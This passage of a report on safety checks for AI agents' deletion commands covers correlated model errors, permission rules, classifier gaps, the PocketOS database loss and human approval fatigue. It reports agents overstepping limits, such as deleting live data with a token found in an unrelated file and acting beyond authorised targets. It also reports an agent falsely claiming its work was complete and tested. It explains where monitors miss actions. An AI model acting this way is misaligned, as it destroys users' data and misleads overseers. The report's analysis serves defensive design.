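Random choice is a low standard of comparison because nearly all models tend to give some of the same wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this. It takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and measures how often both give the same wrong answer. It then estimates the expected agreement from how other models err on the same question. This helps identify which models resemble each other, but a company with two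 checks on a deletion also needs protection from errors common to all models. If a dangerous command is hard for every model, it can get past both checks and the company can lose its data, whether or not the two models are related.

None of these percentages can serve as β, because they mostly describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. A safety check can miss a dangerous command only by answering "allow", so what matters is how often both models are wrong at once. The Colombian test gives some indication of this. All 15 models failed on 1.6% of the questions. If each had been wrong on half of the questions, independently of the others, all 15 would have failed on only 0.003%. Some of the 1.6% may be due to mistakes in the answer key, and legal questions are not dangerous commands, but the gap is too large to ignore.

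Kim and colleagues also tested one model as the judge of another, which is closer to what a safety check does. The judge had no answer key and marked an answer correct if it matched its own. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The effect was especially strong when both models came from the same maker. Similarly, if an agent deletes a volume because it takes the label "archive" to mean "no longer needed", a classifier that reads the label the same way will approve the command.

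### What a second model adds

Suppose the invented company puts a second classifier behind the first instead of the lock. Each is out of service 2% of the time and misses 11% of dangerous commands when it works, so each alone fails to stop 12.8%. Multiplying the two figures gives 1.6%. But suppose both classifiers run on one provider's service and go down together, and the second misses half of the commands that the first one misses. The result is then:

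0.02 + 0.98 × 0.055 = 0.074

The company would fail to stop 7.4% of dangerous commands, so the second classifier would prevent fewer than half of the failures that would occur with only one. The "half" is only an illustration, and a company would have to measure the actual figure for its own pair of models.

The same multiplication appears in proposals to combine people and models. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) pairs a person who misses 20% of hazards with a model that misses 30% and calculates that both miss 6%, but acknowledges that their errors become correlated when people defer to the model.

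How the company combines the answers also matters. With three classifiers and a majority vote, two must object before the system blocks a command. If each independently misses 80% of the difficult commands, a difficult command has a 90% chance of getting past at least two of them, so it is more likely to get through than with a single classifier. Eckhardt and Lee described the general danger of faulty versions outvoting correct ones.

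A safety check can instead block a command whenever any one model flags it as dangerous. In the Colombian test, a voter could not identify which of the 15 models was right, but a check that blocks on a single flag does not need to. By analogy, such a check would miss 1.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 9.5% for the best model alone. It would also block more harmless commands. If each of 15 classifiers wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless commands, together they could block as many as 6%, which would give the staff a strong reason to bypass the check.

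The lock is still the better second check, but it can also fail at the same time as the classifier. If a shared fault, such as one in the program that forwards the commands, causes half of each check's 2% downtime, both are down together 1% of the time. The chance that a dangerous command gets past both then rises from 0.26% to about 1.1%.

### Shared causes to look for

To find shared causes, a designer can list everything each check depends on and look for items on both lists. The table gives six common ones.

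| Shared cause | How it can disable both checks | One way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One breaker supplies both float switches | Give each switch its own supply |
| Credentials | Both checks log in with one account, and its password expires | Use separate accounts with different expiry dates |
| Input data | The classifier and the lock use the same faulty inventory of volumes | Have the lock ask the storage system directly what is in use |
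| Model family | Two related models misread the same command | Make the second check a fixed rule or a measurement |
| Configuration | One update sets both checks to let commands through | Change one check at a time and test it before changing the other |
| Maintenance crew | One technician makes the same mistake on both switches | Have different people service them, on different days |

A check can also fail along with the thing it protects when the same credentials control both. If the account that deletes a database can also delete its backup, one mistaken command may destroy both.

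Such a list includes only known connections. Two products from different vendors may run in the same data centre or use the same underlying model. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public information linking the two models.

A company can instead run both checks on the same dangerous test commands and count how many get past both. This can give a rough estimate, but a strong claim requires many commands. By Littlewood and colleagues' calculation, 99% confidence in a joint failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 test commands without a joint failure. A limit of 1 in 100 requires about 460. The result applies in service only if the test commands resemble those that occur there and the checks have not changed since testing began.

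In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no feasible experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates aviation requires. A designer who multiplies two small failure probabilities to reach such a rate is therefore assuming independence that testing cannot confirm.

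## Where the checks on an AI agent's actions fail

An AI agent's command to delete data can go through several checks before it takes effect, each using different information. Suppose an employee of the invented company asks the agent to "clear out the old test volumes". The agent lists the volumes and picks several to delete, including one called "orders-old". The name suggests that the data is no longer needed, but the billing program reads that volume at the end of every month, and no other live copy exists. The company's lock on volumes in use would not block the deletion, because nothing is reading the volume that day.

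The table lists the other checks in the order in which the command meets them.

| Check | What it works from | What it returns | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The conversation, as far as the agent still has it | Nothing, since it can only influence the agent's next step | The text drops out, or the agent does not apply it |
| Permission rules | The text of the command | Allow, ask or refuse | A rule written for another task also covers this command |
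| Classifier | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Allow or block | The action takes a route without review, or looks authorised |
| Credential and confirmation at the storage service | The request and the token sent with it | The service deletes the volume or refuses | The token permits more than its owner thinks |
| Backup | The data | A copy, when someone asks for one | The copy disappears with the original or cannot be restored |

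### The written instruction

The company's first check is an instruction in a text file that the agent reads when it starts work: "Ask before deleting anything that is not a test volume." The storage system does not enforce this instruction, so it helps only if the agent still has it when it is about to delete something and recognises that it applies.

An agent can lose a safety instruction during a long session. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out the instruction, the agent carries on without it, and the user gets no error message. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, deleted messages from the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. She had told it to wait for her approval, but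 the software apparently dropped that instruction when it compressed the conversation.

Even when the instruction survives, the agent may not realize that its next action would violate it. In the example, the agent believes that "orders-old" is a test volume, so it has no reason to ask. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs on software, computer-use and science tasks and located the first mistake in each. After that mistake, the agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The run still counted as solved because the scoring covered only the project.

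Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared written rules with a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests whatever the agent intends. He tested coding agents with and without a one-page rules file, turned off their permission prompts and tempted them with options such as a destructive shortcut. The agents attempted something forbidden in five of the 90 steps run behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every attempt.

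Five attempts are too few to show whether the file made a difference, and because of an error in his script, Dhuri never tested the file without the gate at most of these boundaries. One result suggests that the file had some influence. In all five runs without the file, one agent used an access token it had found among the project's files, while with the file it tried something similar in one run out of five.

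Two of the file's rules also conflicted on some tasks, and one agent followed the wrong rule, which lowered its score on hidden tests, which it could not see, from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of 36 steps, this agent reported that the work was complete and that all tests had passed, though it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests had passed, and a manager who read only its reports would not have known that anything was wrong.

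### Permission rules

The next check is a list of rules in the agent's software. Each rule determines whether commands that match a pattern run at once, wait for the user's approval or are refused. Suppose an engineer at the company grew tired of approving the same clean-up script in March and wrote a rule that allows every command of the storage tool. In October the command to delete "orders-old" matches the rule and runs at once. Like the jumper on the fuel tank's float switch, the rule solved a real problem when the engineer added it, and nothing in daily work reminds anyone that it is still there.

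Figures Anthropic published in August 2026 suggest that such rules are common. As of June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions that run programs on a computer) run without a prompt. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers much the same in practice. If those are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; if they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about a quarter of all users wrote a very broad one. The practice was also spreading by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

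About 62% of users had at some point switched the permission checks off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic used these figures to argue that auto mode, in which the classifier reviews actions, should be the default, so it had a reason to present manual permissions unfavourably. However, the figures are based on its users' behaviour rather than survey answers.

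Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, but Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to ignore will always be incomplete. The ignored rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode, so someone who switches modes for one awkward task can restore a permission from months earlier without realizing it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a settings file that developers copy along with a project cannot switch the checks off, because a session that finds a bypass setting there starts in manual mode.

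Fixed rules can also check whether a command is valid. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a validator that checks each command's grammar, confirms that the program it calls exists, and looks up whether that program accepts the options given. On 9,930 test commands, the validator caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 10% of the valid ones. The grammar and existence checks alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from options that the validator had failed to extract from help texts and manuals.

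Such a check would not protect "orders-old", because the command to delete it is valid. In Althoubi's tests of file edits, when an agent addressed an edit by line number and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit silently damaged the file in 99.1% of cases. When the edit had to quote the existing text exactly, a mismatch produced an error and left the file unchanged. The company could apply the same idea to deletions by requiring each deletion command to include the volume's owner and having the storage system refuse if the owner is wrong. The agent would have entered "test team" as the owner of "orders-old", and the command would have failed.

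### What the classifier receives

Claude Code sends only some actions to its classifier. Reading and searching go ahead without review because they change nothing. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, on the reasoning that developers can check them through version control, which stores earlier versions of each file. Almost everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services, goes to the classifier unless one of the user's narrower rules already allows it.

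The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations so the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also strips out the results of earlier commands, because a web page or file may contain hostile text meant to influence the decision. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on a test set of dangerous actions. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

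Under this design, the invented company's classifier would receive the request to clear out old test volumes and the command to delete "orders-old", but not the list of volumes, even if that list showed the billing team as the owner. Anthropic accepts this limitation in its own classifier, which cannot distinguish a target the agent looked up from one it made up.

Claude Code's classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or changes to shared resources that the agent did not create. Under its instructions, a general request doesn't authorise every step the agent might choose. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. But the classifier sometimes accepts a vague request as consent.

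When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in the user, or ends the session if there is no user. In one case inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent from killing processes across about two thousand containers and deleting training jobs that were still running.

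More information can improve the classifier's decisions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions to see which the classifier missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from memorising examples. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now also receives a summary of what would be lost.

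### Two very different miss rates

Anthropic's classifier missed about nine of the 52 real actions in its test set, a miss rate of 17%. Even if those actions were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The sample was not random, because it included only actions that an employee refused at the time or that were flagged afterwards, which excluded any action that nobody recognised as dangerous.

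In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete code branches and stored files. In each, the agent was permitted to act on some targets but had to leave similar ones alone. For example, the user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when another job with almost the same name was off limits. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised.

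| How Claude Code handled the action | Unauthorised actions | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier reviewed it | 91 | 64 | 70% |
| It was a file edit, which skips the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All actions | 142 | 115 | 81% |

The third row follows from the formula for an imperfect check that is sometimes out of service, with the share of unauthorised actions that skip the classifier in place of downtime:

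0.36 + 0.64 × 0.70 = 0.81

Even a perfect classifier would have missed 36% of the unauthorised actions, because it would never have received them. If Claude Code had sent every edit to the existing classifier, and the classifier had done no better on edits than on commands, the miss rate would still have been 70%. Nearly all the unauthorised edits occurred in tasks where the records the agent was supposed to clean up were in a file in the project folder. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent used the most natural tool available and was not trying to avoid review. A user would have noticed nothing, because an edit to live records looks the same on screen as a spelling correction.

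Both miss rates can be right because a miss rate depends on the actions in the test. Anthropic's test set contains dangers that somebody recognised in ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues looked for the boundary of what a user allows. They say the two figures are not comparable.

The mix of commands matters in practice too. Suppose a classifier misses 11% of plainly dangerous commands, as Anthropic measured, and 81% of ambiguous ones. The overall rate then depends on how often the ambiguous ones occur:

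| Share of dangerous commands that are ambiguous | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| One in ten | 18% |
| Half | 46% |
| All | 81% |

The second row is close to Anthropic's 17% only by coincidence. The same software may achieve a rate near the top of the table at a company whose staff name the exact volumes to delete, but do far worse if staff write "get rid of the old ones".

False alarms were also more common in the ambiguous tasks. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it reviewed there, or 32%, compared with 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's ordinary traffic. Most ordinary actions are clearly harmless, so they are easy to allow.

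Auto mode still helped somewhat in the ambiguous tasks. With it on, the agent finished 32.8% of the tasks without doing anything unauthorised, compared with 29.7% when Ji and colleagues ran the same requests with all checks off. The gain came entirely from tasks that involved restarting services, where the classifier blocked unauthorised restarts of live systems. The classifier missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it covered a wide range of targets, although differences between the tasks explain part of that gap. The higher miss rate for single targets is worrying when actions are irreversible, because deleting one wrong volume can be as bad as deleting ten.

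The 81% figure is limited because Ji and colleagues used only one model as the agent, ran each request once and used simulated systems. They ran the tests in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. Another model, Claude Opus, labelled which actions were unauthorised, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Many of the actions, such as restarting a service, would also have been fairly easy to undo.

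### Judging a command by its effects

The text of a command may not reveal what it does. Programmers often type "make clean" to remove temporary files, but a separate file lists what to remove, so in some projects the same command could delete the source code. A check that reads only the command cannot determine which files will be deleted, however capable it is.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a different approach, a system called Caper that runs the agent's command before deciding whether to keep the changes. Caper saves the state of the agent's workspace, a closed-off environment without network access, then runs the command there and records what it does. From the recording it produces a short report of the files changed, the passwords or keys read and the connections attempted. A second model compares the report with the user's request. If the model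 approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a second version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Basis for the decision | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
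|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | Does not apply |
| Auto mode, with a different model as the classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's approver, reading only the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same approver, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same approver, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without seeing a command's effects, the approver could reduce harm only by also blocking most harmless commands. Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the approver was still so uncertain that it kept blocking harmless commands. Users would soon switch off a check that stops 62% of harmless work. In one task, a database update also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the command was exactly what the user had requested, but Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

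The twins suit Caper well because Wu and colleagues designed them to hide the harm from anyone who reads only the command. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks by other researchers, Caper's advantage is smaller. Without approval, harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks, compared with 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode's agent and classifier on other companies' models, so the auto mode results don't measure Anthropic's product as sold. When they kept those models and Claude Code and replaced only the classifier with Caper, harm on SABER fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

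An approver could misread an incomplete report as a sign of safety, which would be another silent failure. Caper therefore includes in its report how much of the run was covered, and the approver is instructed not to assume that an effect missing from the report didn't happen. Caper adds little delay. A typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the trial run added half a second to each command that Caper allowed.

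The method is weakest for actions outside the agent's own computer. Caper can restore files in the workspace, but it can't recall an email or restore a deleted cloud volume, so it keeps the network off during the trial run. If the agent tried to delete "orders-old" at a cloud provider, the report would show the attempted connection but not what the deletion would destroy. The approver would again have to judge the command mostly by its text. Caper also leaves file edits to the agent's software, so it does not close the gap that Ji and colleagues found.

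### Credentials and confirmation at the service

The cloud provider receives the request with a token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs. If the token permits deletion, the provider deletes the volume without knowing whether the request came from a person, a scheduled program or an agent that misread a name.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database through such a request. Its founder, Crane, gives the company's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding program Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the system when a login problem stopped it. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, with one request that used a token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume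 held the live data, which was gone in nine seconds. Crane and the AI Incident Database both date the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. He could not have discovered this through ordinary use, because a token with too many powers adds a web address just as well as a properly limited one. The limit he believed in had never existed, much like the missing alert on the Boeing 737 MAX.

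Railway had a safeguard against hasty deletions, but it did not cover requests from programs. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume on the company's website had 48 hours to change their minds, while a program's request took effect immediately. Testing the safeguard on the website would have shown it working without revealing this gap.

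Cursor's agent also had written rules against destructive commands. When Crane asked why it had acted, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. But the agent could recite at least one of the rules afterwards, which makes it less likely that the rules had dropped out of its context, as apparently happened in Yue's case.

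Crane blames Cursor for an agent that ignored its rules, and Railway for offering tokens without limits and deletions without confirmation. Railway disputes part of this. Abdelwahab writes that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Crane wanted a token that could only change web addresses, and a token limited to one project might still have been able to delete that project's data.

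Others put more of the blame on PocketOS. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer called sungkhum asked what the company would change. Someone answered that customers should be fine as long as they did not leave a production key "in a random file". The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticises both the token's powers and the decision to store it in a file. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) notes that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented. A narrower token or a delay on deletions requested by a program would have protected the data whoever was at fault, so a designer doesn't need to settle that question.

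Crane also asks for confirmations that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a message to a person's phone. An ordinary "Are you sure?" adds little protection when the agent that sent the command also answers the question. Railway instead extended its 48-hour deletion delay to requests from programs. The delay needs no confirmation, but it only helps if somebody notices the deletion before the time runs out.

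### The backup

A backup does not affect whether a deletion goes ahead. People turn to it after the other checks have failed, so if it does not work, they may find out only once the data is gone.

PocketOS had backups, but according to Crane, Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, so one request deleted both. Railway disclosed this arrangement in its documentation, but Crane had apparently missed it. His most recent usable copy was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers were arriving to collect their cars. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest.

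On 27 April, Crane reported that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab says that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters. He does not say which copy Railway used. The deletion was therefore reversible, but not in time for the weekend's rentals. PocketOS had mistakenly relied on backups that disappeared with the volume, and then mistakenly thought that no recent copy was left.

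A backup stored elsewhere can still be incomplete, or expire before anyone notices the data is missing. Suppose the invented company's cloud provider also keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. If the agent deletes "orders-old" on the tenth of the month, the volume is permanently erased on the twelfth, but the billing program doesn't look for it until the thirtieth. Nightly backups might not help either if the company keeps each one for only two weeks, because by the thirtieth every remaining copy would date from after the deletion. To be safe, the company has to keep deleted data for longer than the longest gap between uses, which means more than a year for data used in an annual tax report.

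## Alarms and human approval as safety checks

An alarm needs someone to act on it, and the confirmations Crane asked for after losing his database depend on a person deciding whether to proceed. Both work only while that person reads the messages and thinks about them.

People can stop reading approval prompts while still answering every one. An engineer who taps "approve" within two seconds each time keeps the agent running, and the log shows a human approval beside every command. When the invented company's classifier went down, its replies stopped, which a monitor for missing answers could detect. That monitor would not detect an engineer who has stopped reading, because the approvals still arrive promptly.

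The approval rate also does not show whether users review what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click by reflex. But the company acknowledges that most prompts probably concern harmless commands, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of those too.

### Too many alarms at once

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not leave by the normal route. According to the UK safety regulator's investigation report, the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. At 25 alarms a minute, each operator had about five seconds to recognise an alarm, acknowledge it and decide what to do.

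The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the regulator's summary of the case, says that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists other problems, including poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The control panel's graphics gave no overview of the process, so the operators could not easily find the cause on their screens.

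In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than operators can respond to them. Every alarm can be correct, because one fault upsets the flow, pressure and temperature in other parts of the plant, and each of these has its own alarm. Operators have the least time for an alarm when they need it most, so a test on a quiet day would miss the problem and find a working horn and an attentive operator. A monthly average can also mislead. An average of one alarm every ten minutes seems manageable, even if most of the month's alarms come in a single hour.

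Approval prompts can also come in bursts. When an agent's usual method fails, it may try one workaround after another, and each may need approval. If Crane's agent had needed approval for each step while it tried to fix the login problem, the request to delete the volume could have come among several harmless ones.

### Too many false alarms

False alarms wear down attention more slowly. The invented company's agent issues about 14,600 delete commands a year, and we assume ten are dangerous. The company could have the classifier message the engineer on duty instead of blocking commands. The table uses the error rates Anthropic measured for the two stages of its own classifier.

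| What triggers a message | Messages a year | Dangerous commands among them | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every delete command | 14,600 | 10 | 1 in 1,460 |
| A flag from the fast first stage | About 1,250 | About 9 | 1 in 130 |
| A flag that the second stage confirms | About 67 | About 8 | 1 in 8 |

The first design would be the safest if the engineer read every message with equal care, but the engineer will probably read 67 messages a year more carefully than 14,600. The first stage alone would report roughly one more dangerous command a year than both stages together, but it would also send nearly 1,200 more false alarms. If the engineer starts ignoring messages because of those false alarms, the company will miss the other eight dangerous commands as well.

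A person who has dismissed a hundred warnings in a row may no longer pause at the next one, and some people switch the check off. According to Anthropic, its customer Gusto adopted the classifier because "permission fatigue" was pushing engineers towards bypassing the prompts altogether. Radpour argues that a false warning is only a nuisance, while a missed hazard can be a catastrophe. On this view, even a clumsy warning helps because it makes a person pause and reconsider, which may be true when warnings are occasional.

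### Rare targets

A person with plenty of time and few false alarms can still miss something because it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The same group later used X-ray images of luggage, and people missed 20% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 46% when one in fifty did.

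People had time to examine the pictures. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a screener's image stays on display until the screener moves on. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most of the misses to incomplete searches. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and answer "nothing there" before they have looked everywhere.

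Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in people who had just learned the job. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested expert readers of breast X-rays during their ordinary work. Over nine months they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening service, too few to make cancer noticeably more common. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read only those 100 cases, half of them with cancer, they missed 12%.

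People are also more likely to miss the kinds of targets that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An engineer who regularly catches wrong file names may therefore still miss the first command that would delete a database.

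If the company asked for approval of every deletion, about 0.07% of the prompts would be dangerous, rarer than the rarest items in the game. Reading a one-line command differs from searching a cluttered picture, so these miss rates don't apply directly. But *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists experiments that found the effect in many kinds of search, including looking for road hazards, so it is unlikely to be limited to luggage searches.

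The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one improved detection of rare targets. It added short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms.

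*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that some misses happen simply because people get into the habit of pressing the key for "absent" and press it before they have taken in what they saw. When an experiment let people correct their last answer, they caught such mistakes. An approval prompt could similarly wait ten seconds before running a command, so that people have time to cancel it. The wait would be a small inconvenience, and it would matter most for deletions, which can't be undone.

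### One dangerous prompt for each of 1,053 testers

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how well people review an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew it only as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

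Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared these answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well regardless of session length.

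Fatigue or habit could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. If testers who clicked quickly were also more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the fall reflects differences between testers. The low starting rate matters regardless of the cause, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

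Radpour's calculations for a person and a model working together are far more optimistic. Radpour assumes that even a tired person on a night shift catches half the hazards.

### What the human adds

Anthropic reported that the classifier alone blocked 800 commands and the tester alone blocked 6. Subtraction gives the other two cells of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
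|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic did not publish the following percentages, which are calculated from these counts. The classifier alone missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. If the system had blocked a command whenever the tester or the classifier objected, it would have missed 110, or 10.4%. Adding a person's review would therefore have prevented about one in twenty of the classifier's misses.

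The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, probably because some of the missed commands also looked harmless to people. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6, and the combined miss rate would have been 9.5%. The overlap between their errors therefore raised that rate by less than one percentage point. Adding a person helped little mainly because the testers caught so few commands of either kind.

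The overlap may also be less general than it looks, because six is a small number and Anthropic does not say how many different commands the testers saw. If they saw only a few, one or two could account for most of the classifier's misses, and the 5% would reflect how testers reacted to those particular commands.

Letting a person overrule the classifier could make the system less safe. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If those approvals had overruled the classifier, the system would have stopped only 137 of the 1,053 commands, or 13%. A person would probably look harder at a command that a classifier had just blocked for a stated reason, but the study did not test this.

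### From the study to real projects

The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own systems, because nothing they cared about was at risk. Someone who knows that a test environment is disposable may reasonably approve a command that would be reckless elsewhere. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better, and it published the results in the announcement that made the classifier the default for many of its customers.

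Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allowed such use of their data. A model graded the sessions on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the classifier.

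This evidence avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only sessions that the safety systems flagged, which can leave out harm that looked ordinary.

How people respond depends on what they have to review. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, but they reject only 3% of single permission prompts. This suggests that many users read plans closely enough to disagree with them. The gap doesn't measure how much better people are at catching danger in plans, because a user may reject a safe plan for being slow or for solving the wrong problem. A plan also describes the purpose of the work, which a person can often judge better than the wording of a command.

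Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the study if the reviewer has information that the classifier lacks. The test commands were clearly dangerous, so recognising the danger required no special knowledge. The command to delete the volume "orders-old" looks routine, but an engineer who works with the billing team may remember that the monthly invoices depend on it.

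A knowledgeable person could help most with ambiguous requests, where the classifier missed most of the unauthorised actions it reviewed in Ji and colleagues' tests. The study with 1,053 testers does not show how well such a person would do. The user must also notice that a change is high-stakes in time to review it, which may not be possible when an agent runs unattended for hours.

### Sagan's extra guards

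The table assumes that the tester and the classifier don't affect each other, which was true in the study because they decided separately. In actual use, an engineer who knows that a classifier also reviews each command may read the commands less carefully. The formulas for dependent failures assume that adding a check doesn't change the miss rates of the existing ones, but a person's miss rate can change.

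Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, made this argument about the guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that this could reduce security in three ways:

- Every new guard is another person who might secretly work for the attackers.
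- Guards may each do less because they rely on the others, which Sagan called social shirking.
- People who feel better protected may take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how strong these effects are, and that no public data existed on this. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard alone is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn pointed out that a small change in this assumption gives a very different result. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops an attack under three assumptions, if the guards act independently.

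| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% of current effectiveness | Each loses 5% of current effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
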